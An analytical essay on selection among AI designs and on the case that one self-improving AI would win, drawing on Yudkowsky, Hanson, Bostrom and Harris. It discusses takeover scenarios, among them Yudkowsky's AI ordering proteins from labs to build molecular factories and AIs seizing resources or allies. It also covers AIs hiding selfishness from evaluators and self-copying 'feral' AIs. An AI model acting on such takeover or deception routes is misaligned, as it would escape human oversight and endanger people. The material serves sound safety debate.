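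If all seven hold, he wrote, there will be enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations. This means the conditions are sufficient, but his case against evolving corporations and nanodevices works only if they are necessary. The examples in the post support their necessity fairly well for complex adaptations, since a lineage that can't preserve its gains, or never produces anything new, can't evolve an eye step by step.

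Cumulative adaptation requires copying that allows some change (the second condition) but preserves most of what works (the fifth). Encrypted nanodevices copy themselves too exactly to meet the second condition, and corporations copy themselves too loosely to meet the fifth. AI programs could easily meet both. A company can make a million exact copies of a program, deliberately change one, and then copy the changed version exactly. Exact copying would then preserve the designers' changes, and competition could determine which of them spread.

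Yudkowsky's conclusion in 2007 was also narrower than the one he had defended against Metzger in 2004, when he argued that any noticeable selection pressure required the conditions. In 2007 he tied them only to complex adaptations, so if one of them fails, it follows at most that complex new adaptations won't evolve. The mix of existing designs can still change, as a reader pointed out under the post and as Hanson had predicted for uploads.

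## Can selection act on designs that never mutate?

The reader who objected in the comments on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* granted that Yudkowsky's seven conditions might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that evolution can have dramatic results without producing complex structures. The reader gave two examples. In the first, engineers build nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts replication off. A single mutation in one nanobot's code is enough to leave its offspring without a working circuit, so they go on multiplying. If each nanobot copies itself every 1,000 seconds, as in Yudkowsky's example, the mutant would have a million descendants in about five and a half hours.

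The second example was Hanson's race between colonists. A kind of colonist that was very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier, even if the colonists gained little complexity along the way.

Encryption is a good answer to the first example, since the mutant would have no offspring, but not to the second, because the colonists who win were there from the beginning.

### A race between perfect copies

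The colonists, like Hanson's most willing uploads, spread because selection sorts among existing designs. Cumulative adaptation also requires new traits to be built step by step. If a farmer sows two varieties of wheat together and keeps part of each harvest as seed, the higher-yielding variety will make up more of the crop every year, though neither variety has changed.

Suppose there are two programs, Slow and Fast, and that every copy of each is perfect. Fast spreads more quickly because it skips a safety check. At the start, there is one copy of Fast for every million copies of Slow. In each cycle, Fast's numbers grow by r times as large a factor as Slow's. After n cycles, the ratio of Fast to Slow has grown by r^n, so the two are equally common when r^n reaches a million:

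n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(r)

| Fast's advantage per cycle | Cycles until the two are equal | Time at one cycle a week | Cycles if Fast starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (r = 1.01) | 1,388 | 27 years | 2,083 |
| 10 percent (r = 1.1) | 145 | 2.8 years | 217 |
| Double (r = 2) | 20 | 5 months | 30 |

The change is hard to notice until late. With a double advantage, Fast makes up about 0.1 percent of the population after ten cycles and 3 percent after fifteen, but 97 percent after twenty-five. Anyone who inspected a random sample after ten cycles would probably conclude that nearly every program still did its safety check.

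Yudkowsky's resource limit can still end the competition early. Free-roaming nanodevices would use up the Earth after about 132 doublings. A type that starts at one in a million wouldn't catch up by then with a 10 percent advantage, but it would with twice that advantage. The limit mostly doesn't apply to software.

Sorting also differs from "a once-off winnowing", Yudkowsky's phrase for the disappearance of short-lived stars from the night sky. Even if a crisis destroys nine out of ten programs and spares every copy of Fast, Fast's share rises only tenfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. When programs are copied repeatedly, the same advantage raises Fast's share again each time.

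### How exact copying helps the faster type

If copying is instead slightly unreliable, and one in every hundred copies of Fast comes out as Slow, then Fast never catches up with a 1 percent advantage. Each cycle, the ratio of Fast to Slow is multiplied by at most 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999. Perfect copying prevents these errors, so it preserves the differences between existing designs even though it also keeps new ones from appearing.

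Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the general result from Price's equation. If f is the growth factor of each type, and offspring are identical to their parents, the average growth factor changes each generation by

Var(f) / average of f

Var(f), the variance of f, measures how much the types differ. Suppose half the population doubles each generation and half only replaces itself. The average factor is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it rises until only the fastest-growing of the original types is left.

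This guarantee disappears when mutations are common. A fast-growing type may lose to a slower one if most small changes to it are ruinous, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". Harris gives a formula for designs that grow fastest at one ideal combination of traits and more slowly the further they are from it. With two traits, if mutations are typically as large as the range of designs that do well, the population grows at only 38 percent of the ideal rate. If the range is ten times as wide, it grows at 90 percent, so a design that tolerates mutations can beat a less tolerant one whose ideal rate is twice as high. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Exact copying removes the tolerant design's advantage and makes it more certain that the fastest type wins.

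Several readers of the 2007 post also questioned whether selection had to act on whole companies. One suggested, following the economist Eric Beinhocker, that it acts on business plans, which firms copy from each other. Another doubted that a plan stays the same as it passes between people, since human concepts are fuzzy. A third pointed out that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control between the 1930s and the mid-1980s, though they could have copied it. These are good reasons to think management ideas spread slowly and inexactly. But another reader noted that companies also pass on documents and computer programs, which they can copy exactly. If firms run the same few AI programs, selection can favor some programs over others even though the firms themselves copy too loosely to evolve.

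### Differences that encryption leaves

Three years before Yudkowsky's post, Bostrom considered whether exact copying could keep evolution from eliminating eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and interests beyond work. He thought it would deal with copying errors. Someone could check a copy of an upload against the original several times before running it. Even biological parents could scan embryos for mutations, or clone themselves to avoid mixing their genes.

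But copies that are identical at birth can become different later. An upload that rents modules from other minds might combine them in a way that produces unexpected behaviour, and installing a new ability or improving an old one might have similar effects. A person might also become a tireless competitor by growing up or encountering a persuasive idea. To prevent all of this, a society would have to ban experiments, enhancements and any reorganisation of itself. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable.

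In a footnote, he suggested that people could guard against unwanted changes by making "safety pacts". An upload about to alter its mind could leave an unaltered copy of itself in charge, with the power to undo the alteration within a set time. This would help uploads that wanted to keep their values, but it wouldn't restrain those that were glad to become more competitive, since they wouldn't sign a pact.

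Bostrom's main objection was that the dangerous types could be present from the start. If the first population of uploads contained a few who cared only about multiplying, or would give up all leisure to do it, they would "proliferate and eventually dominate", however carefully everyone prevented mutations. He thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would behave this way if they could, and he saw no way to remove them that was both practical and ethical. He therefore called prevention a "non-starter" as the only defence, but thought it could help in particular cases, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

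The last column of the table supports him. Making a dangerous type a thousand times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. Prevention works properly only if there are no such agents at all, which is possible in a small population but unlikely when anyone can create a new agent.

However, a rare type eventually becomes common only if its advantage lasts. A 1 percent advantage has to last for well over a thousand cycles, and markets rarely reward the same thing for that long. If customers, laws or hardware change every few years, a small advantage may reverse before the rare type has spread. The argument is therefore strongest when the advantage is large or the cycles are short. Cycles could be short for uploads, which Bostrom thought might double their numbers in days or less.

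### The price of encryption

Another reader of the 2007 post doubted that designers would encrypt replicators. A machine with an encrypted blueprint has to keep decrypting it, and can't adapt when a new disease appears or its surroundings change. The reader thought these handicaps would probably lead people to build replicators that evolve instead. Most bacteria have no such protection and cause no trouble.

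Someone replied that bacteria are a poor guide because the human body is extremely hostile to them, and they survive on us only with elaborate defences that use a lot of energy. They suggested that artificial replicators could be "a fresh start". If designers kept them all fragile, none would have to use most of its resources to avoid being killed by the others, and no arms race would begin. The first reader wasn't persuaded, and pointed to computer viruses, which had been evolving alongside their hosts' defences for about thirty years because people didn't care enough to get rid of them. Some of these viruses do encrypt themselves, but only to escape detection, and they are written to change their own code after decrypting it.

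Fragile machines can compete with other fragile machines, as the reply says, but the reply fails if one designer leaves out the encryption. Suppose decryption slows a replicator by 1 percent per cycle. An unencrypted rival that starts at one in a million would become as common as the encrypted kind in about 1,388 cycles, even if it never mutates. Selection among existing designs would then remove the safeguard, and the remaining machines could mutate.

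Designers could respond by hunting down unencrypted machines or by flooding the environment with new encrypted ones. The doubtful reader mentioned a similar practice, in which people keep taking in new gut microbes to flush out older, mutated ones. Flooding works if the new supply arrives faster than the unwanted type can multiply, so somebody must control a large enough supply.

### Blind and guided selection

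Sorting can favour safe machines as easily as dangerous ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich stress that which machines spread depends on who is choosing. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His premises require only Lewontin's three conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies. Yet dog breeders have mostly produced meek and obedient animals, often by killing the ones that bit people. His conclusion that selection produces selfish, dominating creatures holds for *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces.

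Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction. They wrote that AI systems were still domesticated, because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself with slight variations and competing in the wild. They added that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, just as some people have bred vicious dogs.

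They also denied that market competition must undo this control. Airlines have competed hard for decades, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can go bankrupt, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. In *Seq Rerun No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader had similarly wondered whether steady boycotts of irresponsible corporations would make corporations "more-friendly".

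The airline example is persuasive where failures are visible and people can tell who caused them. Passengers don't need to understand engines to avoid an airline whose planes crash. But if Fast skips a safety check that matters once in ten years, its customers will see only that it is quicker and cheaper. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well. They answer that breeders got results for centuries without understanding genes. But breeding also had unexpected harmful results, including one of the philosophers' own examples, potatoes that turned poisonous.

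An AI that understands how people are choosing among AIs might hide its selfishness to get selected. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that a Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and acting against it. These are fair objections to an argument from adaptation, in which selection creates selfish AIs, but not to an argument from sorting, which starts with a few deceptive AIs, however they came about, and concerns whether they will spread. Boudry and Friederich set aside catastrophes without a gradual build-up as not Darwinian, but they don't claim that these are impossible.

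They do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They consider it only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution when something spreads without new variation, as most computer viruses do. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain where complex traits come from, but the distinction matters little to someone whose computer is infected.

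### AIs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich expected that AIs that redesign themselves would choose improvements with foresight, and that this redesign wouldn't be blind selection either. Harris models a population of such AIs. Each program proposes successors, which may have almost nothing in common with it, and no line of successors ever returns to an earlier program. The possible designs therefore form an endlessly branching tree. Humans don't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power those successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness.

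In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. A program might propose one slightly less fit successor, which proposes another that is less fit still, and so on until fitness reaches zero. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation. For example, if one program has fitness 3 but its descendants all have fitness 1, and another program and its descendants all have fitness 2, the first line leads by 3 to 2 after one generation. It trails by 4 to 3 after two generations and never catches up.

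Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that at least some fixed fraction of every program's successors are "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only copies of themselves. He proves that, under these assumptions, average fitness converges on the highest level that any line can reach or approach.

Suppose a program has fitness 2, a tenth of its successors are locked copies, and the rest are redesigns whose lines stay at fitness 1. After one generation, it has left 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 of redesigns. The locked copies then double each generation, reaching 3.2 units after four more generations, while the redesigns remain at 1.8. Without the locked copies, the good design would have been lost after the first generation.

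In Harris's model, selection continues even when some designs never change, and those designs make it more reliable. They eventually make up nearly the whole population. Good designs still come from exploration by the other programs, but exact copying preserves them.

Harris also considers human evaluators who can be fooled. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that each part evolves independently. Under the same two assumptions, selection pushes both to their maximum. This supports the worry that people can control selection and still breed deceptive programs. But if evaluators catch deception often enough and cut off the deceivers' computing power, deception lowers fitness and selection works against it. Harris suggests judging AIs by objective tests instead of human opinion, which would remove the reward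 for fooling people, though AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

The model is very simple, as he says. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adjust their plans to what humans do. Boudry and Friederich think that sharing code between lines of AIs would tangle their ancestry and weaken natural selection, but the model can't be used to test this. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others were good.

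### When exact copying would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument still counts against the fear that first led people to propose encryption. Machines that copy their instructions perfectly won't gradually develop new weapons or instincts through copying errors. Anyone who predicts that AIs will acquire them has to explain where the new designs would come from.

Exact copying ends selection altogether only if the population starts with a single design, its copies never develop heritable differences, and nobody introduces a competitor. A world with many AI developers fails the first condition. A single AI that had far surpassed every rival might meet all three, so the argument from exact copying is most convincing to someone who already expects one AI to win.

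## Why was one self-improving AI expected to outrun all others?

The expectation that one AI would win rests on five premises, which its supporters often ran together:

1. Improvements lead to further improvements, because an AI that gets smarter also gets better at making itself smarter.
2. Returns don't fall too fast. Later improvements never become so hard to find that progress stalls.
3. Gains stay inside one project, so rivals can't quickly copy, buy or rediscover what the leading AI has learned.
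4. The lead lasts until the leader is overwhelmingly stronger than any rival.
5. The leader can turn its strength into control of everyone else, and does.

Two of these premises are about growth and three are about rivals. The growth premises are older, and their defenders worked them out in more detail.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent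 machine before 2000.

The conclusion depends on the premise about returns, which Good didn't defend in this passage. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He was comparing machines with human inventors, which doesn't imply that one machine will defeat the others. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) wrote of "such machines", in the plural, bringing giant strides in medicine every month. A timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, quotes Good imagining in 1970 that a "society of machines" might carry on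 after humans died out. Good's intelligence explosion could therefore happen in a world of many AIs.

The same timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), shows that the idea of a single winner also had a separate source. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly come to dominate the world. Other nations would have to hand over power to machines of their own or submit, and the process would end in "a single supreme central authority". Cade's argument, as quoted in the timeline, relies on rivalry between states and doesn't mention machines that improve themselves.

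### Seed AI and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a plan for building an AI. In May 2000, he told the Extropians in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky 2000) that he had published a paper on how to build a seed AI, adding, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The next version of the paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), argued that an AI might eventually be better than its programmers at rewriting its own code. One reason was that it could have a built-in sense for code, as people have for shapes and colours.

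But an AI that rewrites its own code can keep improving only if it also gets better at finding improvements. A compiler is a program that turns other programs into instructions a computer can run, and a good one makes those programs faster. Running the compiler on itself makes it faster too, but a second run gains nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same optimizations. That limit is why Yudkowsky cared about general intelligence and not just speed.

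In a chapter on AI and global risk, written in 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why human progress had never exploded in this way. Human discoveries help us make more discoveries, but the brain that makes them is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could improve its own equivalent of the brain.

Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Yudkowsky wrote that there is a similarly huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. At 0.9994, progress stops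 after about 1,667 improvements in total, while at 1.0006 it can continue without limit. Fermi's team crossed the threshold by adding uranium slowly, layer by layer, which shows that steady effort can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used the same reactor to explain why speed also matters. The reactor's k was 1.0006, but its neutrons took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of them emerged late. If none had emerged late, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. An AI's growth similarly depends on how soon it can reinvest its gains. It can rewrite software or rent computers quickly, but a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment returning 1.001 times the sum invested every hour is far better than one returning 100 times the sum after a year, because reinvesting the hourly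 returns multiplies the original sum by about 6,300 in a year.

Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy. Fermi could calculate when his reactor would become critical because he understood uranium, and nobody understood minds that well. The reactor shows that a threshold can exist, but it gives no evidence about whether AI will cross it.

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence on returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* hadn't taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that brains hadn't become drastically harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence against sharply falling returns, but it doesn't show how much a slightly better brain would help in designing the next one, because evolution improved those brains from outside.

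He also described two alternatives. In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in ability needs many times more effort than the last, and AI hardly changes the economy. Chess partly supports this, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power to keep raising its rating at a steady rate. In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1 for the economy as a whole, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work.

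### Bostrom's growth relation

Bostrom put the dispute into a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, gives it in *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. As Grace noted, the formula is true by definition, so the forecast comes from claims about how the two quantities will change. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise when an AI reached human level, because people would invest more in it. It would rise again after what he called *crossover*, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

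Suppose an AI is past crossover and its ability, I, starts at 1. Its optimisation power is equal to I, its recalcitrance is I^a, and time is in years. The formula becomes

dI/dt = I / I^a

If a is zero, the AI's ability, I, grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Otherwise, after t years, I = (1 + a × t)^(1/a). The table shows how long the AI takes to reach three levels of ability when a is 0.1, 0 or −0.1.

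| Change in recalcitrance with each tenfold gain in ability | 1,000 times the starting ability | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 26 percent (a = 0.1) | 10 years | 30 years | 69 years |
| Stays the same (a = 0) | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | 20.7 years |
| Falls by 21 percent (a = −0.1) | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | 8.7 years |

All three AIs start at the same rate and are hard to tell apart for the first year or two. But in the top row each thousandfold gain takes longer than the one before, while in the bottom row each takes half as long as the one before. The formula for the bottom row gives infinite ability after ten years, which no real machine could achieve, so recalcitrance must eventually rise. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reviewed limits that computation places on self-improvement.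 For instance, no program can sort a long list by comparing pairs of items without making a certain minimum number of comparisons. Such limits guarantee that growth will slow, but perhaps only after the AI is far beyond human ability.

Bostrom thought an AI near human level might be easy to improve. For example, it might read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it much more hardware. He therefore considered a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) more likely than one lasting decades or centuries.

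Grace thought this case was weak. She asked why an AI that could read so fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. If extra hardware was cheap and useful, the AI's makers would have bought it earlier. Someone replied that a human-level AI might earn or steal money to get new resources, though this would help a small team more than a government project. Grace also questioned how soon crossover would come. She estimated that if Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, its own staff would save about 0.05 percent of their working time, so the improvement would hardly speed up the next one. This kind of feedback would become strong only once a project supplied most of what it used.

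Grace's objection about reading has held up well, since today's language models read much of the internet during training. But it applies to one-off gains, and an AI that became much better at AI research could still speed up its own development after those gains ran out.

### Why fast growth doesn't guarantee one winner

Two AIs can both grow explosively. Suppose two projects are on the same row of the table, but one starts three months after the other. If recalcitrance stays the same, the leader is always 28 percent ahead. If recalcitrance rises, the lead shrinks from 13 percent after ten years to 6 percent after thirty. A small head start becomes overwhelming only if recalcitrance falls. In that case, the leader is nine times as able as its rival after nine years and about 276,000 times after 9.9 years.

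Even this result assumes that each AI learns only from its own work. Suppose the second project can steal, buy or work out each of the leader's discoveries within a week. It can then do whatever the leader could do a week earlier, so the leader is only about six times as capable, instead of 276,000 times. The step from fast growth to a single winner therefore depends mostly on the premise that gains stay inside one project.

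In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also allowed for many AIs improving together. He asked whether "an AI trying to self-improve, or a global population of AIs" could become critical, meaning that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average (k above 1). A population can be critical even if no member is, because each AI uses what the others discover, as scientists already do.

One reason to expect gains to stay local is that ordinary workers may not be able to match a better mind, however many there are. Yudkowsky thought that bigger or faster minds would usually be worth more than a larger number of minds, and that better-designed minds would be worth most of all. No number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. This is a good answer to the claim that one AI must be insignificant beside billions of humans, but it is less convincing when applied to a rival AI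 of nearly the same quality, which could use many of the same improvements. Hanson made sharing between projects a central issue in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

Grace raised a related problem in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Before crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project that depends on outside chips and published research probably has rivals that use them too.

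Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the American programme. A four-year lead would be decisive if the takeoff lasted a week, but might not matter if it lasted fifty years. The required lead also grows as rivals improve. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

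### From a lead to control

Members of Grace's reading group tried to work out how large a lead would amount to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take over the world. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

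Another reader replied that an AI could steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano thought theft was more likely to work against the leader, since governments could seize the property of a company that was becoming too powerful. This argument is strong if the AI needs factories and offices that an army can reach. Christiano agreed, though, that a very fast, unexpected rise in ability could give a decisive advantage.

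Yudkowsky imagined a way for an AI to get ahead while owning little. After improving its software and renting more computers, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build tiny molecular factories. It can then make its own computers and machines without human help. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, but no such factories followed. Prediction was therefore easier than the story suggests, or the later steps are much harder.

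The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answered that Bostrom was interested in intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future, so other kinds mattered less. This clarifies which kind of intelligence the argument needs, but the premises about how intelligence grows must then be about that kind too, because an AI might become brilliant at writing AI software and still be poor at winning wars or persuading governments.

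Reading-group members also argued over historical cases. One pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, answered that an AI could also win human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war. That is a plausible way to gain power without an army, but the AI would have to end up more powerful than its allies after the war.

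A country or an AI with a large advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it didn't conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argued that many of the constraints on humans might not apply to an AI. People usually refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss, even if they could double their money. But an AI that wanted to make as many cheesecakes as possible, and valued each one equally, would accept a 60 percent chance of doubling its total and a 40 percent chance of ending up with none, because on average it would end up with 20 percent more.

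Bostrom also thought governments are held back by moral rules, by disagreement among the many people who would have to take part, and by doubt about whether a victory would last. A superintelligence might have no such rules, need no one's agreement, and judge its chances much better. These are good reasons not to use America's restraint as a guide. But an AI wouldn't necessarily seize power, since its goals might be modest or include respect for people's freedom. A leading AI with modest goals might still want to stop rivals from building something that threatened those goals.

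### The selection that remains

If all five premises hold, the competition ends after only a few rounds of selection, and the losing AIs can grow only if the winner lets them. In Yudkowsky's summary, the future of intelligent life from Earth could then depend mostly on the preferences of whichever AI first achieved strong self-improvement. On this view, it makes sense to study how to give that AI good goals and keep them fixed, and there is little reason to ask which AIs would do best in a long competition.

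Selection could still affect which AI becomes superintelligent first. Yudkowsky observed that an AI that would take centuries to get there doesn't matter, because civilisation will keep "flipping through the deck" of projects until it finds a faster one. This selects for speed in a single round, and it favours careless projects if they are quicker.

Selection could also shape the winning AI during its development. Yudkowsky thought one way an intelligence explosion might begin was in "a soup of self-modifying systems governed by a fitness evaluator", a program that selects which systems survive. The first AI's goals would then depend partly on what the evaluator had rewarded.

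## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute in 2008?

In their late 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether the gains from AI would stay inside one project. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky thought the growth would be *local*, with one AI pulling far ahead of everyone else mainly by using its own improvements. Hanson expected many firms to share in it. Local growth would leave natural selection little to act on, because competition would end early instead of continuing among many AIs, as it would if firms shared the growth.

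*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's posts and many of their comments, along with guest posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman, who wrote the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. In the debate, "foom" meant an AI's explosive self-improvement. According to the LessWrong wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

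Early in the debate, Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and its impact and risks would be almost unprecedented. People might build it by writing the code by hand or by emulating human brains, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Hanson thought emulations would probably come first, while Yudkowsky thought hand-written AI was more likely to.

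Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky's later posts suggest that he thought it much more likely than 10 percent, because he listed a gradual, widely shared takeoff among the things his analysis didn't allow.

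### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because most tools need thousands of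 small insights to work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools hadn't sped up his engineering enough to produce the next round of tools. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Yudkowsky's forecast hard to check against history, because he could say the same of any earlier team whose progress didn't accelerate.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider if early wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is narrower if information leaks, or if firms use common standards or own shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and suggested additions, including reproduction, since a successful competitor that divides into differing descendants is more likely to produce a varied group than to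 dominate alone. But he put this among the factors that other people focused on, and wrote that he paid most attention to how an AI's output feeds back into its ability to improve.

### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson based his forecast on history, which he saw as long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate. He counted four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. He expected another within roughly a century, which would take a few years at most. The economy would then take between a week and a month to double. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth Hanson predicted would also seem explosive to anyone alive today.

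Hanson expected this growth to be worldwide because of how the earlier jumps had spread. Chimpanzees couldn't use what humans learned, so humans left them behind. People could copy farming and industry from their neighbours, so those jumps produced less extreme winners and losers. He therefore expected one AI to take over only if the barriers to sharing were more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farmers or factories.

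Yudkowsky saw no reason for this trend to continue once the researchers' own minds began to improve. He also thought that calling farming, industry and self-improving AI the same kind of event assumed most of Hanson's conclusion.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's alternative against the same history. Yudkowsky had written in June that growth enters a new epoch when an invention changes the process of invention, and gave sex and science as examples. Hanson replied that farming probably came from accumulated knowledge of plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speedup if the earlier ones hadn't reliably done so.

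Yudkowsky's main answer was that fossils and population figures are poor measures of how fast a search for better designs is going. He may have been right, but this left his theory with little historical support. Hanson's four jumps are also a very small sample, and he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before.

### When growth feeds on itself

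Yudkowsky used *recursion* to mean a lasting loop in which a system's output improves the process that produces it. He illustrated it with a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 of interest every year. If the man spends the interest, his income rises once and then stays flat, but if he reinvests it, his income grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky suggested telling a strong loop from a weak one by changing the output and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had had 2018 computers in 2008, computing power would have doubled every 17 months instead of every 18, because the engineers would still have thought at the same speed. But if the engineers were uploads running on their own chips, chips 64 times as fast would let them do 64 times as much work in a day.

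He put the second case into an equation. Let t be calendar time, let y be the total time the researchers have experienced, and suppose that the speed of their computers is e^y. Then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. The researchers' experienced time becomes infinite when t reaches C. In steps, the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the second takes 9, the third takes 4.5, and all the doublings together take less than 36 months. Yudkowsky said that physical limits would prevent this and that the example was unrealistic anyway. Among other things, it made minds faster but no better.

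In this example, everyone on Earth is an upload running on the same kind of chip, so the whole civilisation speeds up together. A strong loop can therefore produce an explosion without giving any one project an advantage.

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In *Hard Takeoff*, he added that an AI could also jump ahead without much recursion. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but could take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. He expected another jump when the AI understood AI research well enough to do the work of human researchers.

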